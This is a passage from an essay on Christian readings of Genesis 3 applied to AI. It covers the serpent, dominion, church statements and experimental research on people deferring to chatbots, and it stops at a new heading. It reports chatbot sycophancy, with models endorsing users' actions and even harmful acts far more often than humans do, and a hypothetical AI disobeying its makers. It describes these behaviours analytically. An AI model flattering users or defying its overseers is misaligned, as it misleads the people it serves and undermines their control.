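A serpent cleverer than the humans is a problem for the older view that the image of God is reason. On that view, people rank above animals because they can reason, so an animal that reasons better than they do challenges their rank. If the serpent is cleverer, the reversal reading must base human rank on either the royal interpretation of the image or God's command in Genesis 1:28 alone.

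Psalm 8 supports the view that human rank rests on office, at least in relation to animals. The psalmist looks at the moon and stars and wonders why God pays any attention to human beings. He mentions no talent that would explain their rule over the animals, and treats that rule as a gift to creatures who look insignificant.

The psalm is much weaker evidence for human rule over Satan, because it places human beings a little below God or the angels. Beale's essay appeals to verse 2, where God silences "the enemy", because an Aramaic translation identifies this enemy as the devil. But that translation was made centuries after the psalm, and the Hebrew word is an ordinary one for a human opponent.

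Hebrews, which quotes the psalm, helps more. It says that God has put everything under human beings, but that "at present" nobody sees this (2:8). So it too separates people's rank from their power. It presents the psalm as fulfilled in Jesus, whom God made lower than the angels for a little while and then crowned. It also says that God has not put the world to come under angels (2:5), which implies that human beings will eventually rank above them. But that is a promise about the future. In Eden the couple would still have ranked below the angels, so Kline's Adam cannot judge Satan just because he is human. He needs a special appointment as guard of the garden, and the evidence for that appointment is weak.

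The argument from office therefore works for a clever animal but only partly for Satan. Even with animals, it establishes who must decide and answer for the decision, not whether the decision is good. Dempster told Naselli that he regretted neglecting the Bible's wisdom books, in which people master the earth by using their minds and fearing God. He also pointed to Job, where God describes Behemoth and Leviathan, two beasts that no human being can tame. Human beings may hold the office over such creatures, but they cannot control them.

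### What the first sin was

Theologians have offered several accounts of what the couple's sin was, and in most of them the serpent's rank matters little. The simplest is disobedience. In his next lecture, Kline treats the prohibition as deliberately arbitrary. God had already given people every fruit tree for food, and there was no common-sense reason to treat one tree differently, so the couple had only God's word to go on. This makes the prohibition an excellent test of obedience, and the couple would have failed it just as badly if they had eaten on their own initiative. The reversal reading is compatible with this account, but the account doesn't need it. Kline holds both, and never quite explains how the eating can be both the test and the anticlimax.

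Pride, or the wish to rule oneself, fits the reversal reading less comfortably. Crossway's *In the Beginning God Created a King* imagines the couple telling God, "We will take the crown for ourselves." People who want the crown do not mean to obey anyone, least of all a snake. The two accounts can still both be true if the couple sought independence but ended up following the serpent's suggestion. In that case, though, the sin was their ambition and the reversal was an ironic result of it, so they would have committed the same sin if an angel had flattered them into it.

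Distrust of God is easier to combine with the reversal. In Bible Gateway's *The fall of man (3:1-24)*, the serpent makes God look selfish, and the couple's resulting distrust leads them to disobey. People who stop trusting one source often start trusting another, and here the other source was an animal. Calvin combined the two accounts this way. Alexander does something similar, blaming the couple's disobedience on a lack of faith a few pages before he faults them for obeying an animal. Even so, distrust is a complete explanation without the animal, since anyone could have spread the same slander.

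The remaining account goes back to Irenaeus, who thought that God meant human beings to grow up slowly and become like him in time. On this view, the couple's sin was to take too early what God intended to give them. Ansell develops the idea from other biblical passages. The Israelite children in Deuteronomy 1:39 do not yet know good from bad, which suggests that such knowledge comes with age. In Genesis 18, God eats with Abraham, and then the two discuss whether destroying Sodom would be just. Ansell thinks God might have shared the knowledge of good and evil with Adam and Eve over a similar meal.

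Ansell also finds a hint that the prohibition may have been temporary in the story of Joseph, who refuses Potiphar's wife, the one thing in the house that his master has kept from him. Joseph later marries the daughter of a priest named Potiphera, so a pleasure that was wrong with one woman became right later with another. Ansell admits that this alone proves nothing about the tree, and he is right, because God never tells the couple that the prohibition will end.

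Ansell connects impatience to the reversal more closely than anyone connects the other accounts to the reversal. On this reading, the couple needed to know good from evil to govern the animals well, and they should have waited for God to teach them. Instead, they tried to get this knowledge from the creation they were supposed to guide. A sin of impatience doesn't require an adviser of any particular rank, but rank matters somewhat here because a ruler who takes his standards of judgment from a subject can no longer judge that subject.

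This is probably the best modern argument for the fourth premise, though it does not make the serpent's low rank essential. Ansell's general charge is idolatry, and people can make an idol of an angel as easily as of a snake. Paul condemns exchanging God for any creature, though he lists the images that idolaters worship in descending order, from human beings to reptiles (Romans 1:23), which could suggest that the lower ones are worse.

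### Bonhoeffer on being ruled through technology

The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer connected lost dominion with machines long before anyone connected it with AI. He gave the lectures on Genesis that became *Creation and Fall* in the winter of 1932-33, as a young lecturer at the University of Berlin. Christian Ethics Today's *Called to Be Creatures* places them in the context of the economic depression and political upheaval of the time. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, before the course ended.

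*becoming estranged from the earth* (Goroncy, 2010) quotes Bonhoeffer: "We do not rule; instead we are ruled." Bonhoeffer says that human dominion over the world is an illusion and that people are the world's prisoners and slaves. He calls technology "the power with which the earth seizes hold of humankind". Because people no longer rule the earth, he says, they lose it as their home and become strangers to it.

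Bonhoeffer does not connect any of this to the serpent. The passage comes from his comment on Genesis 1:26-27, where God makes human beings in his image to rule the earth. In his discussion of Genesis 3, his main interest in the serpent is its question about what God really said, which he treats as the first conversation about God. Anyone who cites him for the claim that obeying a machine repeats what happened with the serpent is adding a connection he does not make.

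His explanation of how people lose their rule is also nearly the opposite of the reversal reading's. He argues that people lose dominion because they seize it for themselves instead of accepting it from God. "There is no dominion without serving God," he says. This is closer to the account of sin as self-rule, and it does not require anyone to take a machine's advice, since a factory can govern a worker's whole day without persuading him of anything.

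Bonhoeffer is more useful for the fifth premise, that AI is a made thing under human rule. The commission to rule does not mention artefacts, so it is unclear why being mastered by a machine should count as a reversal. In Bonhoeffer's passage, the earth gains power over people through technology, and subduing the earth is part of the commission. A machine that dominates its makers is then a part of the earth that they have failed to subdue. Bonhoeffer asserts this without arguing for it, and not every theologian would agree. Kline sees technology as one way people still exercise some dominion after the Fall, and as a stopgap until God gives them glorified bodies that will not need spaceships.

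Bonhoeffer's view of creation is another reason to be careful about citing him in support of the reversal reading. According to the abstract of *Creation*, a handbook chapter on his theology, as a student he gave a limited role to the "orders of creation", the social structures that some German theologians believed God had built into the world. His later work can be read as a reaction against them. He came to hold that people know only a fallen world, in which good and evil are mixed, and that they cannot perceive God's creation apart from Christ. This does not refute the reversal reading, which takes its ranking from a verse rather than from observing nature. But he would have been suspicious of anyone who claimed to know exactly where each thing, including a new machine, belongs in the created order.

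## How theologians, pastors and churches apply Genesis 3 to AI

Bonhoeffer wrote about machines in general and never connected them with the serpent. Christian writers have since made that connection, but they give AI different roles in the story, and its role determines who is at fault and who should behave differently.

| AI's part | Who stands for Adam and Eve | The fault | Who should change |
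|---|---|---|---|
| The serpent, as adviser or master | People who use AI or live under its decisions | Obeying something they should rule | Users, by keeping decisions in their own hands, and owners, by not ruling people through machines |
| The serpent, as flatterer | Users | Growing used to flattery and easy rewards | Users, by limiting their exposure, and makers, by building systems that flatter less |
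| The forbidden knowledge | Developers and promoters | Wanting to be like God | Developers and promoters |
| Adam | AI itself, with human beings in God's place | Disobeying its makers | Makers, by keeping control of what they build |

The reversal reading requires people to obey something that ranks below them, so only the first row fits it. A flatterer can have any rank, and people who want to be like God can sin without an adviser. A machine that disobeys its makers does upset the ranking, but in that case people are the victims rather than the sinners they were in Eden.

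### Tools and taskmasters

Miles DeBenedictis, who writes a newsletter as pastormiles and builds AI products, makes the fullest argument that AI or its owners can take the serpent's place. In *Tools, Not Taskmasters* he starts from Psalm 8 and Genesis 1:28, where God gives human beings authority over the rest of creation. He points out that the commission to rule covers fish, birds, livestock and the earth, but not other people, so anyone who manages people as a resource is claiming an authority that God never gave.

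He contrasts this with Isaiah 14, in which a boastful speaker says "I will" five times and plans to set a throne above the stars. DeBenedictis identifies the speaker as Lucifer and reads the boasts as a plan to seize the authority God gave human beings and use it to rule them. Ansell's point that the poem mocks a human king does little to weaken this argument, because DeBenedictis mainly needs an example of someone gathering power over everyone else, and a king of Babylon also fits.

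His test for any use of AI is a single question. Does it extend people's capacity to rule creation, or does it transfer rule over people to a system or to whoever controls the system? He sorts the answers into three classes:

- **Creative extension.** A writer drafts faster, a pastor researches the background to a sermon, or a small business builds software it could not have afforded.
- **Surveillance and scoring.** A system tracks people's behaviour, scores their compliance and decides what they may have access to.
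- **Labour extraction.** An employer replaces workers with AI and keeps the gains.

He admits that most real cases are mixed. A hospital may use AI to speed up diagnosis, which extends a doctor's capacity, but also to rank patients for treatment by their predicted social value, which puts patients under the system's rule.

DeBenedictis spends only a few lines of this argument on Genesis 3. He says the serpent redirected the couple's trust from God to a false promise of independence, and that subjugation "began with a whisper, not a chain". But most of his examples are closer to coercion than persuasion. People who are scored by an AI system or lose their jobs to one have not taken its advice. Their situations fit Bonhoeffer's account of people mastered through technology, and the Egyptian taskmasters of Exodus, better than they fit Genesis 3, where the serpent persuades the couple without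 forcing them.

DeBenedictis approves of AI research for sermons because the human being is still "in the seat", but such research includes the use of AI most like listening to the serpent. A pastor who asks a chatbot what a passage means and preaches the answer without checking it has taken a machine's word for what God said. DeBenedictis's question doesn't help the pastor find out whether he is still in the seat. For that, he would have to ask whether he weighed the answer, which is reliance, or merely adopted it, which is deference. The Young Life post on AI is much shorter but comes closer to this problem with its line about humans abdicating responsibility to an animal.

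Company control of AI also complicates the ranking. DeBenedictis thinks AI has no will and carries out the goals of the people who design and deploy it, and he counts five to seven companies in control of the most advanced models. If he is right, someone who obeys a chatbot may really be obeying the people at a company. Some people would then have gained power over others, but no creature would have risen above its rank. The same objection applies to a devil speaking through the snake, and the reply is the same. The user sees only a machine, as the couple saw only an animal, so he knowingly submits to something he thinks ranks below him.

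DeBenedictis offers one useful biblical case for separating office from ability. In Luke 10, seventy disciples return amazed that demons submit to them in Jesus's name. On his reading, humans, who rank below the angels, could command fallen ones because someone above both had authorised it. This is better evidence than Kline's for human authority over superior beings, although it involves a special commission and again concerns demons. By the same logic, a user could have authority over a machine that outperforms him at everything he asks of it.

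DeBenedictis also takes seriously the Christians who welcome AI, one of whom urges believers to "Take Dominion over AI" and use it for God's glory. They compare it with the printing press, which spread the Bible. He replies that no press owner could decide at scale what got printed, while a few companies can shape what AI produces. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because governments and churches licensed and censored printers for centuries. He advises using AI while watching what it does to people. He applies this advice to himself, and discloses that he wrote the article with AI tools he had built to work with his own voice and research.

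### The serpent as a flatterer

Drake Osborn, a pastor in Waco, Texas, worries more about AI's flattery than its power. His essay in Mere Orthodoxy opens with a joke he shares with young people in his congregation, in which the evil ring from Tolkien's novels talks to Bilbo in the gushing style of ChatGPT. He thinks they all laugh because they have all experienced this kind of flattery.

Osborn distinguishes chatbots from search engines. A search engine can help someone pursue a bad idea, but it does not present itself as a person who likes the user. He argues that once a tool appears to have a personality, it can influence its users and is no longer neutral. He adds that sycophants flatter for gain, and that chatbot companies want business. Researchers have measured chatbots' sycophancy in experiments, so his starting point does not depend on the joke.

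Osborn then reads the serpent in Genesis 3 as a sycophant. It opens by asking whether God had banned every tree, an absurdly easy question because God obviously had not. Osborn thinks Satan "plays dumb so Eve can play smart". The serpent then offers her secret knowledge, hints that God is being stingy, and leaves her looking at pleasant fruit. Osborn matches these to the power, freedom and ease that AI seems to offer.

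The best evidence that the serpent flattered Eve comes from Milton, whom Osborn cites through C. S. Lewis. Milton's serpent tells Eve that she is beautiful and deserves to have angels serve her. In Genesis the serpent does not compliment the woman, and it contradicts her when she says the fruit will kill her, whereas most sycophants would avoid contradicting someone. But its promise that she would be like God is flattering on any reading, and if Ephrem was right that the couple were already greedy for the fruit, the serpent also told her what she wanted to hear.

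Osborn asks how people who get used to accepting praise and unearned ease from a chatbot every day will refuse the same things from Satan. He therefore worries about exposure to chatbots in general, including ones that quote the Bible. His conclusion does not depend on whether demons are present in chatbots, which he leaves open. He turned down a service that would have converted his sermons into discussion guides and recap emails. As an alternative he offers the church's communion, in which Jesus tells people to take what he has given, whereas the serpent told them to take for themselves.

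This is a prediction about character, and Osborn gives no evidence that people who use chatbots are worse at resisting other temptations. Such habits could plausibly spread, but people have long lived with flattering salesmen and advertisements, and some have learned to discount the praise.

Osborn's argument doesn't depend on rank, since a human flatterer could teach the same bad habit, but it would combine well with the reversal reading. Courtiers have often ruled kings by praising them, and such a king may feel more powerful than ever while doing whatever the courtier suggests. Flattery could therefore explain why users would willingly give up their full authority over a machine, which DeBenedictis's examples of surveillance and lost jobs cannot explain.

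Perrine's *My Phone is My Fig Leaf*, a short 2014 retelling published by Christianity Today, casts technology as the serpent, eight years before the release of ChatGPT. Technology is "more crafty than any other creaturely wisdom". It advertises an hourly question to the woman and tweets that she will not die. In the curses, God condemns technology to eat falsehood and exaggeration all the days of its advertising, and the couple will idealise themselves on social media and then feel rejected.

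Perrine keeps the serpent among the creatures, so her version has everything the reversal reading needs. But she keeps God's speech to Adam much as it is in Genesis, where his fault is listening to his wife and eating from the tree. God never faults the couple for listening to technology. Her subject is mostly shame and the wish to be admired.

In *AI*, the doctor and ethicist John Wyatt (2026) describes a scene from the television series *Westworld* in which a visitor wonders whether a woman is real or a robot, and she asks whether it matters if he can't tell. To Wyatt, her question sounds like the serpent's. He thinks a simulated person is a lie and that AI companions are an assault on the image of God. He has also become convinced that chatbots can occasionally be a channel for evil and occult powers, like "a kind of high-tech Ouija board". DeBenedictis, by contrast, thinks a demon could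 no more possess an AI than a spreadsheet.

Wyatt's reasons for suspecting spirits are weak. He notes that engineers cannot explain precisely how these systems work, and that developers trained them on much cruel and abusive writing. Both facts have ordinary explanations, and the second is enough to explain why a chatbot might suddenly turn malevolent. If demons were involved, the user would also be obeying a being more powerful than himself, which is the same difficulty that Satan raises in Eden.

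### Developers who want to be like God

Other writers put the people who build and promote AI in the place of Adam and Eve. In *The Serpent's New Promise* (The American Spectator, 2026), Francis Sempa borrows from Whittaker Chambers, an American who left communism for Christianity in the 1930s. Chambers called communism man's second-oldest faith, because the serpent had already promised in Eden that people would be as gods. Sempa sees the same promise in AI. He says its promoters have "listened to the Serpent" and expect it to replace God-given intelligence with a human substitute and to end mistakes, suffering and perhaps even death.

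Sempa compares AI to the serpent whispering the promise, but he also treats it as the thing its promoters hope to gain, and later as an idol with an altar. His argument needs only the promoters' ambition. He is also wrong to claim that AI is silent on good and evil. Chatbots constantly answer moral questions, and that is a large part of why pastors worry about people deferring to them.

Good Faith Media's *AI and the Ancient Quest to be Like God* (2026) extends the charge from developers to humanity at large. In this account, Adam and Eve tried to seize knowledge they should have received through their relationship with God, and near-limitless access to information now tempts people to think they can rise above being human. The article contrasts this with the teaching of Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, that God became man so that people might become god. On that view, likeness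 to God is good, but only when it is received as a gift.

This warning fits grand ambitions better than ordinary use, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract is not trying to become divine. The comparison with Eden can also be very loose. In Christianity Today's *A.I. in the Garden of Eden*, a sermon illustration taken from the columnist Peggy Noonan, the bitten apple on the Apple logo reminds her of Adam and Eve, although Genesis never identifies the fruit.

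The temptation of Jesus in the wilderness may suit the promises of AI companies better than Genesis 3 does. Christianity Today (2025) compares the devil's offers in that story with AI's offers of ease and justice. Jesus refuses, so the story gives preachers an example to follow as well as one to avoid.

This charge applies the account of sin as pride, not the reversal reading. Developers' pride and the public's deference to AI are separate problems, since people could obey a modest engineer's system and ignore an arrogant engineer's. Curing developers of pride would therefore not solve the problem of deference.

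### AI as the disobedient Adam

Nick Spencer of Theos, a Christian think tank in London, casts humans as the maker and AI as the disobedient creature. In *Rebellious Creation*, Spencer (2025) responds to a BBC radio programme on which Joanna Shields, a former executive at Google and Facebook, worried that a superintelligent model might decide to do something its programmers didn't intend. Spencer says he has not heard a better summary of Genesis for a long time. He reads Genesis as the story of a maker who creates something unlike itself and means it to be good, but the creation becomes confident in its own intelligence and disobeys. He imagines a cocky young AI demanding that an older model show it Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, because it cannot see him.

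Spencer leaves out the serpent. In Genesis the woman eats the fruit after talking with the serpent about it, but in Spencer's version the creation eats it "for some reason, deep inside the Black Box of Eden". Because nobody in his version takes bad advice from a creature, it is the least like the reversal reading. Its closest ancient parallel is the beast that attacks Seth in the *Apocalypse of Moses*, where a subject also rises against its human ruler. But that revolt is a punishment for what Eve had done, and Spencer does not suggest that human beings would deserve a rebellion by AI.

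His comparison is playful, and he said in January 2025 that he thought such an AI unlikely, but it raises a serious difficulty for AI's makers. Christians have generally held that God is not to blame for Adam's sin, because Adam was free. Engineers usually cannot make this defence when their system does harm, since they may have built the fault in or failed to look for it. The comparison also puts human beings in God's place, the position that Sempa accuses developers of wanting. Spencer seems to have noticed this, because he ends by wondering whether people would treat a rebellious creation as graciously as God treated his own, and who would volunteer to go into the machine to save it.

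### Southern Baptist statements

Churches have been more cautious than essayists, and their documents on AI mostly argue from Genesis 1 and 2. American evangelicals published a statement of principles in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, released it, and about 65 leaders initially endorsed it, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). Its twelve articles cover subjects such as medicine, war, work and privacy.

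In the first article, the signers deny that any part of creation, including technology, should ever "be used to usurp or subvert" the dominion that God entrusted solely to humanity. This supports the fifth premise, that AI is a made thing under human rule, because it counts technology as part of creation. It does not go as far as the reversal reading, because the usurper it describes is a human being who uses technology as an instrument, not a machine that gives people orders.

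The signers come nearer to that in the third article, which appears in ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a later guide for churches. They approve of using AI to inform moral decisions and accept that it often processes data better than humans, but deny that people "can or should" cede moral responsibility to it. On this view, a user who defers to AI is still responsible for the result. Genesis 3 would have illustrated this well, since the man and the woman both shift the blame and are punished anyway. The signers instead cite Romans, Galatians, 2 Peter and 1 John, and they cite Genesis 1 and 5 for the article on dominion.

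Wayne Grudem and Ray Ortlund, both prominent defenders of male headship, signed the statement, although it gives dominion to humanity as a whole without distinguishing between men and women. So even convinced complementarians have found the shorter chain sufficient for a warning about AI.

Some early readers wanted more from the statement. Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon and reviewed it before publication, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, thought it was stronger on theology than on practical problems.

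Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting partly answered Parker in June 2023. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, they declared that the Fall has damaged every part of creation, including how people develop and use AI. They use the Fall to explain why things go wrong with technology in general, not to describe a pattern that users repeat when they consult a machine.

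The same resolution separates office from ability more clearly than most of the essays do. The delegates call human beings "the pinnacle of the created order" but also predict that AI will surpass human ability in particular ways. They see no contradiction because they base human worth on a status God granted, not on ability. A machine cleverer than humans therefore does not threaten their rank, just as the serpent's greater cleverness did not.

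The ERLC guide applies its six principles to twelve situations a pastor might face. The principles cite chapters 1, 2, 5 and 9 of Genesis but never chapter 3. The ERLC's researchers recommend that pastors preparing sermons use AI only after studying the passage themselves, and never as a substitute for that study. This helps keep reliance from becoming deference, because a pastor who has already formed a view can test the AI's answer against it. The researchers give similar advice about a seminary student who has AI summarise his reading, and point out that people new to a subject do not know what they are missing.

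AI has not become a regular subject of Southern Baptist resolutions. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists eleven from that June's meeting, none about AI itself. In the closest one, on the physically gathered church in a digital age, the messengers accept digital tools as an aid but deny that these can replace the personal ministry of pastors and members.

### The Vatican on delegated power and idols

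The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments that Pope Francis approved, discusses delegation in more detail. It draws on Genesis 2:15 to describe human beings as cultivators and keepers of creation who use their intelligence in cooperation with God. The note argues that people who use AI for a task and follow its results remain responsible for the power they have delegated. It quotes Francis's distinction between a machine, which makes a technical choice among options, and a human being, who can decide. It also warns users against relying too heavily on AI for decisions and advises caution about letting algorithms judge people on their past behaviour.

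Unlike the Southern Baptists, the Vatican gives intelligence a large place in the image of God, which could be awkward when machines outperform people at many intellectual tasks. It responds partly by defining human intelligence broadly, to include the body, relationships, love and the search for truth, and says that AI performs tasks without thinking. It also insists that human dignity does not depend on any skill, so people who are unconscious or not yet born still have it. This second answer is safer because it would hold however much AI improved, whereas the first relies on a claim about what machines cannot do, which might have to change.

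The Vatican comes closest to describing a reversal of rank in the note's section on AI and God, where it warns that people may treat AI as something greater than themselves and so create a substitute for God. It adds that AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least seems to. It then quotes the Book of Wisdom, in which a man is better than the objects he worships because he has life and they never had it. It concludes that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work".

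The argument from idolatry applies to AI more directly than the argument from the serpent, because an idol is an artefact and nobody has to explain how a commission to rule animals extends to machines. Wisdom also explicitly faults the worshipper for bowing to something beneath him, a complaint God never makes in Genesis 3. Ansell's example, the bronze snake that Hezekiah smashed, was likewise an artefact that people worshipped. But idolatry is too strong a charge for most deference. Hardly anyone would say that a driver worships his phone when he follows a bad route because the software suggested it, even though he has stopped using his own judgment.

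Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that founded modern Catholic teaching on labour and capital.

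Leo opens with the tower of Babel, which people built together out of ambition, and with Nehemiah, who led the people in rebuilding the walls of ruined Jerusalem after the exile. These stories suit a letter to a society that is building a powerful technology, because both lead readers to ask what the work is for. Neither includes a creature whose advice people should have refused, so a preacher who wants to warn against obeying AI would still have to turn to Eden or the passages on idols.

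### Scholars and recommendation systems

Hardly any scholarly work applies Adam and Eve's obedience to the serpent to AI. Scholars have written about AI and related ideas, especially the image of God, dominion and idolatry. *Algorithmic Idolatry and the Imago Dei*, a paper listed by the Evangelical Theological Society, compares the ambitions of AI and transhumanism with Babel and doesn't discuss the serpent. Babel's story of overreaching builders suits the comparison because transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.

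*Toward a Language of Creation*, in Christian Scholar's Review, discusses AI in terms of humanity's commission to rule creation, and holds that this authority continues after the Fall. This agrees with Hess's reading of Genesis. It also helps the fifth premise, because if Adam and Eve had permanently lost their authority by listening to the serpent, their descendants would not rank above AI and there would be no ranking to reverse.

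An essay in Contending Modernities, from the University of Notre Dame, discusses AI-generated videos of Eden. In one popular TikTok clip, Eve is a slim, blonde influencer who is alone when she takes the fruit. The essay points out that in Genesis her husband was "with her". A viewer who knew the story only from the clip and didn't check it against the Bible would miss the main evidence that the man also went along with the serpent.

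Writers on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what appears in people's feeds, also tend to leave out the serpent. The Gospel Coalition's *Is My Algorithm Tempting Me to Sin* explains that social media feeds once showed posts in chronological order but now show what each user is likely to engage with, so they can exploit a person's particular weaknesses. The article cites Jesus's warning to watch and pray, and God's warning to Cain that sin is crouching at the door. It could also have quoted the end of that verse, where God tells Cain that he must rule over sin, because this is the closest these chapters come to a command to master a tempter.

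Seen and Unseen calls the TikTok or Facebook feed "an alarming mirror into the soul". On this account, the software tracks what people linger over and shows them more of it, so it gives them what they really want, whatever they say they want. This is much closer to Philo and Augustine than to Calvin. Philo and Augustine placed the serpent inside the person, as pleasure or the suggestion of a sin, and the temptation in a feed built from a user's own desires also starts inside the person.

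The inward version also describes the experience of scrolling better than the reversal reading does. A recommendation system seldom gives advice that its user could believe or reject. It selects what comes next, and the user keeps watching. He may give it his attention for hours without adopting its judgment on anything, except perhaps on what deserves to be looked at. The comparison with the woman and the serpent is more natural for a chatbot, because the user asks a question and gets an answer he can act on.

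## Evidence from experiments, usage data and surveys on deference to AI

The sixth premise of the argument from Eden to AI is that people defer to AI where they ought to judge for themselves or obey God. Whether they defer is a factual question, and researchers have gathered a lot of evidence on it since 2025. Much of this evidence concerns influence, which is weaker than deference. If a chatbot gives a man five arguments and he changes his mind, it has influenced him, but he may have weighed all five. He defers only if he adopts a judgment because the chatbot made it.

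Deference is hard to observe when the advice is correct, because people who copy the answer and people who check it first give the same answer. Experimenters therefore deliberately give wrong advice.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

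People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent right when it was set to answer wrongly. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong.

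The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how common deference was, partly because it leaves out the questions on which people never opened the chatbot. With those included, people followed its wrong answer about 42 per cent of the time. Some of them would also have made the same mistake unaided, since people working alone got more than half the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy of about 14 points is a better guide. On roughly one question in seven, wrong advice led people to miss an answer they would otherwise have got right. They also rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so at least some of them were checking.

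In a second experiment, with 485 people, those given a 30-second limit followed wrong answers 72 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent without the limit. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had got it right, but this did not eliminate the pattern. Across all three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled them 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

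Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and contrast it with using a tool such as a calculator for one part of a task. Their distinction is close to the one between deference and reliance. But they infer surrender from people's answers, and someone who was convinced by the chatbot's explanation would give the same answer as someone who copied the chatbot blindly.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, largely avoided this problem by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, which leave little to reason about. The chatbot they used almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In three of the five experiments, some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The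 table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Advice | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% / 6% | not tested |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44% / 3% | not tested |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
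| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

With no money at stake, people without the chatbot answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with it answered 9.2 per cent. In the second experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, and those without it rated theirs at 30.

These participants have a reasonable excuse, since they didn't know the answer, chatbots often do, and a wrong guess carried no penalty. That excuse is weaker when money is at stake. In the third experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no chatbot. The excuse also doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because some people must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the chatbot's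 wrong one. These people most resemble Adam and Eve, who already had God's word about the tree when the serpent contradicted it.

People also sometimes reject correct advice from AI. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong on a quarter of the trials. Participants rejected about 39 per cent of its wrong advice, but also about 28 per cent of its correct advice. They followed more of the correct advice when it was presented in one way rather than another (77 per cent against 68), but apparently more of the wrong advice too (65 against 56). The presentation changed how much they followed the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes. A preacher who persuaded these people to trust AI less might only have led them to reject more good advice along with the bad.

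The experiments with deliberately wrong answers are the best evidence of deference, but neither team compared the chatbot with a human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues find the deference to AI striking compared with older research, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's opinion. But moving a third of the way makes sense only for something like a numerical estimate, not for an answer like the colour of a turtle.

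### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, are the source of the widely repeated finding that chatbots side with users 49 per cent more often than humans do. They gave 11 AI models three sets of prompts and counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

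- **General requests for advice (3,027).** Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher.
- **Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly (2,000).** The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those authors 51 per cent of the time.
- **Statements describing harmful acts, including deceit and forgery (6,560).** The models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

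According to Stanford (2026), where the researchers work, the 49 per cent figure covers the first two sets. It is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The Decoder, describing the researchers' chart, puts individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate of 39 per cent. So on ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of users' actions, more than twice the human rate. Taken literally, "49 per cent more often" would mean about 58 per cent.

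The Reddit comparison is less informative because the researchers selected posts on which the human verdict went against the user, which made the human rate zero. The human answers to the general questions were also not typical of what a friend might say. They came from professional columnists and from the replies that Reddit users voted highest, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). That version gives the overall figure as 50 per cent, which is why both numbers circulate. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which are old by late-2026 standards. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it has not disappeared.

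The 49 per cent figure measures how chatbots behave. To measure how people respond to them, Cheng and colleagues ran three further experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them more. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

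This is influence, but the researchers' own evidence suggests that little of it was deference to AI as such. In another of the experiments, 801 people read replies to an imagined quarrel, and the replies affected their judgments about as much whether they believed a person or an AI had written them. The direction of influence also fits poorly with the sixth premise, because a user who hears his own opinion repeated back has not given up his judgment for someone else's. Sycophancy research does support Osborn's starting point, that chatbots flatter people.

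### Persuasion in open argument

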